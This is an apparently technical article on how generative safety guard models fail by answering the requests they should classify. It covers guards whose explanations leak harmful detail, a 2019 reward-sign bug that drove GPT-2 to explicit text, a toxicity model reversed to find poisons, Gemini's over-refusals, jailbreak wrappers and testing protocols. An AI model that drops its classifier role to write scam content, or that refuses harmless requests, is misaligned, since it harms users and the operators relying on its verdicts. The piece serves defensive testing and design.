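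Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GuardReasoner* (2025) calls its guard "explainable" for this reason. The explanation helps a human moderator check the verdict, but it has to describe the harm to some extent.

Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. A guard might explain its verdict with "The user wants help with fraud", which is no use to a criminal. It might instead describe how the email would pose as a bank and invent a deadline, which is slightly useful. Or it might illustrate the danger with a few sample lines, which are the harmful content itself.

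All three explanations can come with the correct label, "unsafe". A strict parser would accept the verdict, and the verdict probability could be close to 1, so the checks that detect helpful mode would miss the problem. A product that shows explanations would block the request but still display the sample lines.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends keeping the visible explanation to one or two sentences, or a few bullet points. Its sample explanation does little harm, since it notes that a post compares a protected group to animals but doesn't repeat the comparison. However, the model also reasons in a separate channel, which OpenAI describes as hidden from the final output, and the guide advises developers not to cap the output length if they can avoid it. Even if an operator asks for a single-digit verdict, the model may write several paragraphs of reasoning first.

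Developers can also train a guard to go into detail. For *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a guard for text, images, video and audio, a language model wrote the reasoning examples used to train it. The paper includes the instructions, which tell that model not to apply "refusal behavior", to cover as many harmful elements of the input as it can find, and to ground every step in the input. If the guard learns both habits, its reasoning should repeat harmful details that the user or the main model has already written, but not add new ones. This does little damage when the guard repeats a user's own words back to them, but an output guard might block a dangerous answer from the main model and then reveal part of it in the explanation.

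For each prompt, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes a "safe hypothesis" in favor of the most innocent plausible reading and an "unsafe hypothesis" in favor of the most harmful one. For the question about killing a frozen program, the unsafe hypothesis might be that the user wants to disable someone's security software. The guard may therefore put into words a harmful idea that the user never had in mind. Writing both hypotheses is still a sensible way to catch disguised requests, and an interpretation is much less dangerous than instructions.

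### How much harm the reasoning contains

Nobody seems to have measured how often guards' explanations contain usable harmful detail. The available figures are for assistants that reason before they answer.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, a model's reasoning and its final answer. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote, marking 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers as unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to get a prohibited item past airport security. The model refuses, but only after describing ways to do it in its reasoning.

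Earlier work suggests the same. *ReasoningShield* (2025) cites research finding that reasoning often hides more unsafe content than the final answer does. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tells its safety judge that a model's thinking may expose harmful content even if the model ends by refusing.

The 46% is still a poor estimate for guards. Two of the four models that Wu and colleagues used were "abliterated", meaning edited to suppress refusals. More than half of the prompts were unsafe, and many contained deliberate attacks. The totals alone don't show how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer, the pattern closest to a guard that gives the right verdict with a harmful explanation. An assistant deciding how to answer also has a reason to work out how to do what the user wants, whereas a guard only has to recognise what that is.

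A second guard could check the first guard's explanations, but existing guards are weaker at this kind of text. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, and 14 scored highest on prompts, lower on final answers and lowest on reasoning. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. WildGuard scored 86% on prompts and 60% on reasoning. The best guard for reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84%.

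It's also unclear how much the reasoning helps the guard. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that when a guard generated its reasoning again, the verdict almost never changed, which suggests that the verdict was already set before the reasoning. Adding reasoning to the same base model didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. OpenAI's guide claims that asking its own guards for an explanation makes them reason more carefully and catch subtler cases, but it gives no figures. The results may disagree because of the tests used, as the 2026 paper acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tested guards with shortened reasoning, a compromise that would at least leave less room for harmful detail.

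A model that grades harmful content can also write samples of it on request. OpenAI's guide lists generating examples as one thing policy writers may want to do with its guards.

### When a safety measure changes the content

Some products change a doubtful request or reply instead of blocking it. For example, a rewriting layer might add words to an image request before it reaches the image generator, or use a language model to soften a reply.

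A safety layer that rewrites content has to produce text every time it acts, so it can make things worse without malfunctioning. For example, a layer that removes threats from messages might turn a scam email threatening to close the victim's bank account into a politer version that more people believe. Because the layer never outputs a verdict, the operator can't detect the problem by noticing that one is missing.

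Google's image generator shows how a measure against one harm can cause another, though the failure may not have involved a rewriting layer. In early February 2024, Google began letting its chatbot Gemini make pictures of people. According to MobileSyrup (2024), users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and those who asked for America's Founding Fathers got non-white figures. Google soon paused the feature.

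In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had wanted to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent or sexual pictures. It also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to return images of people of more than one ethnicity. But he said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, he added, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

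Raghavan blames "our tuning", which usually means further training but could loosely cover other adjustments. He doesn't mention software secretly adding words to users' prompts, so his account neither confirms nor rules that out.

Gemini's failure had a different cause from helpful mode. Gemini was supposed to make images, but it applied a reasonable rule to requests where the rule didn't belong. The refusals were ordinary false positives. Google's tuning was meant to stop Gemini from leaving people out, but it led Gemini to make pictures that misrepresented history, which is a different kind of harm.

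Gemini's errors could reach users more easily than a guard's text usually can. A product can keep a guard's decision and discard the rest of what it writes, but it has to show users the picture they asked for.

### The reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write the kind of text that they had told their human raters to mark down most heavily. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. The method worked as follows:

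1. The language model wrote four possible continuations of a passage.
2. Human raters chose the most positive one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r.
4. Further training changed the language model so that its continuations scored higher.

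The reward model was partly a safety component, because it steered the language model away from explicit text. It was also built from a language model, but its output layer returned only a score, so it couldn't write anything, like a guard with a classification head.

Training on the score alone tends to produce gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

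R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have made the output incoherent, presumably because the penalty would have reversed as well and rewarded the model for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals seem to have cancelled out for the penalty, which left an objective of this form:

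R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The model was now looking for text that the raters would hate and that still read naturally.

The bug can have a very large effect. With the correct objective, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each continuation by e^(r/β), where r is the continuation's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the bug, the factor becomes e^(−r/β). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model writes an explicit continuation once in 1,000 attempts and an ordinary one otherwise. The explicit one scores −4, the ordinary one scores 0, and β is 0.4. Correct training reduces the chance of explicit text to about 1 in 22 million, while training with the bug raises it to about 96%.

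The real model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem afterward. They call the result "maximally bad output" and suggest that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota production line. Their account is one paragraph long and has no measurements, but they were describing their own mistake and had little reason to exaggerate it.

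The reward model recognised explicit text correctly throughout, and the more accurately it did so, the more reliably it led the language model towards such text.

A reward model can also learn the wrong preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. Training an assistant with that reward model could produce a result like the one in 2019 without any bug in the code. Microsoft (2026) also found that a training technique normally used to make models safer can remove their safety behaviour when the reward changes.

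### The toxicity predictor that searched for toxicity

Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, who reversed their objective by mistake, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins reversed theirs on purpose to see what would happen. They published the result in 2022, as Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

Two of the researchers, Urbina and Ekins, worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software proposes new molecules as possible medicines. The software normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease target and penalises it for predicted toxicity. The Swiss government invited the company to a conference to speak about how such technology could be misused. To prepare, the researchers made the software reward predicted toxicity instead.

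In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers withheld the details of their approach from the published article.

The toxicity predictor still estimated how poisonous a molecule was, but in the experiment the software used those estimates to find the dangerous molecules it would normally avoid.

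Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the result is easy to overstate. A search for the highest predicted toxicity also tends to select molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates, so some of the new ones may be much less toxic than predicted. The known agents are better evidence, since their toxicity doesn't depend on the prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, similarly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the particular molecules were toxic.

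### Where the comparison with helpful mode fails

These cases suggest that a component able to recognise or describe harm can also help produce it. A guard may reveal too much when it describes harm, and a model that only recognises harm can guide another model towards producing it.

Helpful mode fits this pattern imperfectly. A guard that answers a request is using abilities left over from its earlier training, and it doesn't need to recognise the request as harmful. It could write a scam email the same way it would write a birthday invitation.

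| Case | What goes wrong | Who can cause it | Would checking for a missing verdict catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful mode | The guard answers the text under review | Anyone whose messages reach the guard | Yes |
| A harmful explanation | The guard includes too much detail | Anyone whose messages reach the guard | No |
| Gemini's images | Google's tuning applied too widely | Any user, without meaning to | No |
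| The 2019 reward | A bug reversed the training objective | Someone who can change the training code | No |
| The toxicity predictor | Researchers reversed the search objective | Someone who controls the software's scoring | No |

The last two cases required a changed objective rather than a misread prompt. A user's message could not have reversed the sign of the reward in 2019. After the reversal, every training step pushed the language model further towards text that the raters would reject. Ziegler and colleagues normally trained on 2 million continuations, which is more than enough for a model to learn to produce the worst text.

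In helpful mode, nothing pushes the guard to be as harmful as possible. Its weights don't change, so it may judge the next message correctly, and its answer is only as harmful as the request and its earlier training make it. The polite customer-service message and the article about coffee in Young's preprint are what one would expect from such a failure. The 2019 case is therefore a bad guide to how harmful these replies are likely to be. But causing the 2019 failure required access to OpenAI's training code, whereas a single message from a stranger may be enough to send a guard into helpful mode.

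The cases also call for different precautions. Using only a guard's scores rules out both helpful-mode replies and explanations that reveal harmful content. It would not have prevented the 2019 failure, because the reward model already returned only scores and a different model wrote the text.

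## Testing for the failure and designing it out

Accuracy scores can't show whether a guard goes into helpful mode, so someone has to look at what the guard wrote.

### A test protocol

1. Fill in the guard's official template with the same software the product uses, and keep the production settings, including the temperature and the token limit. Send a few plain questions first. If the verdict probability isn't close to 1 on those, the set-up is probably wrong.
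2. Save every raw output with its verdict probability, and restrict access to the file, because it may contain harmful text.
3. Count the outputs that exactly match one of the guard's documented verdict formats.
4. Sort the rest into verdicts in an unexpected format, garbled text, refusals and answers. Everything except the misformatted verdicts is role abandonment, and the answers are helpful mode.
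5. Have two people judge separately whether each answer is harmful, without knowing which guard wrote it.

Only the last step requires a judgment about harm, which is useful because the labels in public test sets are often disputed. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with a benchmark, and concludes that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. The guard's developers were judging by their own policy and had an interest in the result. But even if they were right, correcting the labels would change only the guard's measured accuracy, not whether each output was a verdict.

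In a large test, software will have to do most of the sorting, and people should then check random samples of both the flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose a program flags 200 of 2,000 outputs as answers. Reviewers read 100 flagged outputs and find 90 real answers, then read 100 unflagged ones and find 2. The estimated total is 200 × 0.90 + 1,800 × 0.02 = 216. Without the unflagged sample, the estimate would have been 180. The estimate of 36 missed answers is very uncertain, because 2 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, or between 4 and 127 missed answers. Reviewers should therefore read more unflagged outputs than flagged ones. Young doesn't estimate how many answers his length check missed.

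The test should include harmless requests, since a guard can abandon its role on those too. Pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests are especially informative. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built such pairs to study a different kind of safety classifier. One pair matches a request about printing passable banknotes at home with a harmless one about printing stage money. They then put both requests inside the same jailbreak text, using 261 different wrappers. If a guard answers both requests, the wrapper probably made it drop its role. If it answers only one, the request matters as well.

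### How many prompts are enough

If a guard fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 145 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,445 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

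The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a first test. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 300 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. For the eight guards in which Young reported no helpful mode, 1,445 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.2%, even if his check caught every failure.

Those bounds assume independent trials, but variants of one jailbreak aren't independent. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants in each family and r is the correlation between their results. With five variants per family and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 1,445 prompts then carry about as much information as 482 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.6%. Adding 50 new families of prompts is therefore much better than adding 50 variants of an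 old one.

Adding more prompts to a test set won't reveal the failure rate in real traffic, because testers pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble. Suppose a guard answers 12% of jailbreaks and 0.1% of ordinary messages. In a test set where 65% of the prompts are jailbreaks, it fails 7.8% of the time. In a product where 0.5% of messages are jailbreaks, it fails about 0.16% of the time, and more than half of the failures come from ordinary messages. An operator could reweight the test results to match the product's traffic, but only if the testers' jailbreaks resemble those that real attackers send. Attackers also reuse prompts that work, so the real rate can rise after one of them finds such a prompt.

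The better measurement is to run the guard on a random sample of the product's own messages without acting on its output, which engineers call shadow deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to find how often Anthropic's new safety classifiers would flag production traffic. It would also work for counting missing verdicts.

### Separating the possible causes

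Template mistakes, a guard model's origins as a chat model, and pruning could each explain some of Young's results. Separating their effects requires running the same prompts through versions of a guard model that differ in only one respect.

Testing the effect of chat ancestry requires guards built from the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with at least three training runs of each, because a single run can go wrong. Testing the effect of pruning requires Granite Guardian 3.2-5B and its unpruned parent. IBM also retrained the smaller model after pruning it, so the comparison needs a third version with the same extra retraining but no pruning, which IBM is best placed to make.

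Every guard should then receive every prompt twice, once in its official template and once in a simplified format that puts the policy in a system message and the request alone in the user message.

| Suspected cause | Official or simplified template | Pretrained or chat starting model | Unpruned or pruned guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template mistakes | Failures nearly disappear with the official template | Little difference with the official template | Little difference with the official template |
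| Chat ancestry | Failures continue with the official template | Far more failures in guards built from the chat model | Little difference |
| Pruning | Failures continue with the official template in the pruned guard | Little difference | Far more failures in the pruned guard |

Mixed results are quite likely. For example, building a guard from a chat model might matter only when the template is wrong. That guard would then fail often with the simplified format and hardly ever with the official one. Young also suspects that weak safety fine-tuning contributes to the failures. Researchers could test that by training the chat-built guard on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 verdicts and checking whether the failures become rarer.

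Six newly trained guards and three IBM versions, each tested with two templates on 1,445 prompts, would produce about 26,000 outputs. That is a modest amount of computing. With a separate set of prompts for each version, about 310 per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13.6% to half that rate. Using the same prompts for both versions usually takes fewer. The analysis then needs only the prompts on which the two versions disagree:

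χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts on which only the first version fails, and c is the number on which only the second does. Young used this calculation, McNemar's test, to compare the guards' accuracy. If 30 prompts fail only with the simplified template and 8 fail only with the official one, χ² is 22²/38, or 12.7. If the template made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

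### Guards that cannot write

An operator doesn't have to wait for the cause, because some designs make a written answer impossible. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small guard from the company Fastino Labs that returns only scores. It uses an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't predict the next word. It works as follows:

1. The software writes the names of the tasks and labels in front of the text under review, with a marker before each label.
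2. The encoder reads everything together, so the hidden state at each marker reflects both the label and the text.
3. A small network turns each marker's hidden state into a score.
4. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the software converts the two scores into probabilities and picks the higher one.

The labels are part of the input, so an operator can choose which of the trained tasks to run without changing the model. This provides some of the flexibility that makes generative guards attractive. But Zaratiana and colleagues leave wider tests with other label sets to future work, so it isn't clear how well the guard would handle a policy it was never trained on.

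The table gives average F1 scores on five sets of prompts. The HaloGuard figure is an average of its published scores on those sets. Zaratiana and colleagues measured the times for a 64-token text.

| Guard | Weights | Writes its verdict? | Average F1 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | No | 87.7 | 26 ms |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | Yes | 93.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Yes | 88.7 | 426 ms |
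| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | Yes, one token | 69.6 | 85 ms |

GLiGuard is about as accurate as Qwen3Guard in this comparison and 16 times faster. Its developers took these measurements and ran the other guards with a standard, fairly slow generation function. Much of the difference also comes from the length of the verdict. ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard but five times faster, because its verdict is a single token.

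GLiGuard has some weak spots that its average score doesn't show. It scored 74.3 on XSTest, against 94.7 for WildGuard, when the developers tested how well guards judge replies to harmless questions that look dangerous. It also flagged the fragment "Like a gun?" as violence and missed harmful requests inside long stories and role-plays. Role-play is a suspected trigger of helpful mode too, so replacing a generative guard with GLiGuard might turn some helpful-mode replies into ordinary false negatives, where the guard doesn't write a scam email but the request for one could still reach the main model.

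### Classifiers that read the main model's activations

Another kind of classifier, called a probe, works on the hidden states that the main model produces as it reads a request. The simplest version multiplies a hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A probe adds very little computation because the main model already computes the activations h that it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as the main advantage over sending the text through another language model. A probe can misjudge a request, but it can't answer it because it doesn't generate text.

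Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow the signal through every layer of the main model. For each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful prompts from safe ones and measure how far a new prompt lies along it. This measurement tends to rise from layer to layer for harmful prompts, and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. A very small network then classifies the prompt from seven features of these measurements, such as how steadily they rise. For a typical 32-layer model, the method stores only 262 kilobytes of directions, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a separate guard with 7 billion weights.

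They report an average F1 of 89.3 on eight test sets with their best main model, compared with 87.8 for the best of four unnamed guards. But the eight scores they list for that guard average 90.3, so the guard did slightly better. They also claim to beat every guard on one set of jailbreaks whichever main model they used, but their table shows this for only one of the four main models. Their method is still impressive for its size. Overall, it roughly matches a good guard on one main model and falls behind on the other three.

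Probes have two practical costs. The operator needs access to the main model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an online service usually doesn't have. Each new main model also needs a new probe and labelled examples to train it. Wu and Wei measured how the error falls as the number of labels grows. They define error as the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of examples the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. For one type of probe on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, trained to tell true statements from false ones, they found

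E = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 × N^−0.22

N is the size of the main model in billions of weights, D is the number of labels, and F is the lowest error the model can reach. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. The constants change with the task and model family, and the fit is off by 0.03 on average, so an operator can't use these numbers for harmful requests. But they suggest that a few hundred examples may be far too few.

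Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a probe and send anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and needed about one-fortieth of the computing of one large classifier run on every exchange. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found one jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

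The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about, so an organization with a broader policy should expect more refusals. In the version Cunningham and colleagues tested before adding probes, the second-stage classifier was a fine-tuned language model. Such a model can't cause helpful mode if the software reads only a score from it. Theirs probably does, since they set numerical thresholds.

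### Keeping a generative guard

There is still a reasonable case for guards that write. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two arguments for writing labels instead of adding a classification head. The guard can reuse what its base model already knows about language, and it can name a detailed category of harm without a separate component. The smaller HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven sets of prompts, while the best earlier guard in the comparison averaged 87.0.

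HaloGuard's lead over GLiGuard doesn't prove that writing out a verdict works better than using a classification head, because the two guards differ in almost every other way. HaloGuard's developers trained it on about 1.2 million examples made for the purpose, and they used the training portions of some benchmarks as style references. A fair comparison would train the same base model on the same data, once with a classification head and once without.

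HaloGuard's training may also help prevent helpful mode, although its developers had a different aim. They put both harmful and harmless requests inside the same role-plays, false claims of authority and code blocks, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat the wrapper as a sign of harm. Because each example still ended in a verdict, the training also gave the guard practice at classifying the kind of text that might otherwise lead it to answer the request.

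An operator who keeps a generative guard can also limit the damage with software around it. The most tempting method is constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest before the guard picks a token. If only "safe" and "unsafe" are allowed, the guard can't write a scam email.

But constrained decoding forces a verdict without returning the guard to its role as a classifier. Suppose the guard assigns 99.9% of its probability to words that would begin an answer. Constrained decoding discards that and picks the verdict from the remaining 0.1%, where a trivial difference can decide between "safe" and "unsafe". The result looks like any other verdict, so strict parsing won't catch it, and at a low temperature the guard may repeat the same arbitrary verdict every time. The software should therefore record the verdict probability before it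 removes the forbidden tokens. Structured outputs, which force a guard to fill in a fixed form, have the same weakness. If the form includes a free-text field for an explanation, the guard can also write the email there.

A short token limit is simpler. With a cap of five tokens, a guard in helpful mode can write only a greeting. The cap also saves time, but it rules out written reasoning and may cut off the category of harm. An alarm that goes off when the probability of a verdict is low detects the failure itself, and if the software checks that probability before generating any text, the harmful content is never written. The operator has to choose the threshold carefully. If one harmless message in 1,000 falls below it, a product with a million messages a day will have 1,000 false alarms a day. Some hosted guards may not return token probabilities, and a guard that reasons first writes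 text before its verdict, so the check can't run before any text is generated.

Strict parsing that fails closed requires only an exact list of verdict formats, but that list isn't always available. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes its guard's output as a short sequence of tokens and then adds "exact emitted format to confirm", apparently a leftover drafting note.

A second guard helps only if it fails on different prompts. Suppose two guards each go into helpful mode on 2% of jailbreaks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.04%. If the second guard fails on half of the prompts that defeat the first, both fail on 1%, which is 25 times more. The failures of two guards built from the same chat model with similar data could easily overlap that much. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signals, so adding a probe to a generative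 guard probably helps more than adding a second generative guard.

Running two guards on every message also adds false positives. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts in its main tests. Two guards with that rate and independent errors would wrongly flag 8.4% if either could block a request. In HaloGuard's multilingual tests, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, so adding it as a second guard could make a product nearly unusable for customers who write in those languages.

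### Comparing the remedies

| Design | Can the guard abandon its role? | Can it write harmful text? | Can the failure still have an effect? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head or encoder | No | No | No, but wrong labels remain | Less freedom to change the policy |
| Probe on the main model | No | No | No, but wrong scores remain | Access to the model's internals, and new labels for each model |
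| Constrained decoding | Yes | No, if only labels are allowed | Yes, through an arbitrary verdict | Hides the failure |
| Short token limit | Yes | Only a few words | Yes, if the parser fails open | No room for reasoning |
| Alarm on verdict probability | Yes | No, if the check comes first | No, if the product then blocks the request | False alarms |
| Strict parsing that fails closed | Yes | Yes | Only if the text is shown or logged | Blocks some harmless requests |
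| Second guard | Yes | Yes | Less often | Time, and more false positives |

For a new product with a stable policy, a guard that returns only scores is the simplest choice, if it is accurate enough on the product's own messages. An operator who often needs to rewrite the policy has good reason to keep a generative guard, and can combine several of the easier measures. The software would check the verdict probability before generating anything, cap the output at the length of the longest valid verdict, and show users a fixed message after a block.

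When the verdict is missing, the product can send the request to a second guard of a different kind before deciding whether to allow it, as Cunningham and colleagues do with suspicious traffic. If 1% of messages have no valid verdict, the second guard reads only that 1%, so its false positives affect very few people. If the second guard also returns no verdict, the product should block the request.

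The operator should rerun the test after any change to the guard, the template or the software library, since even a new default token limit can make the failure worse.
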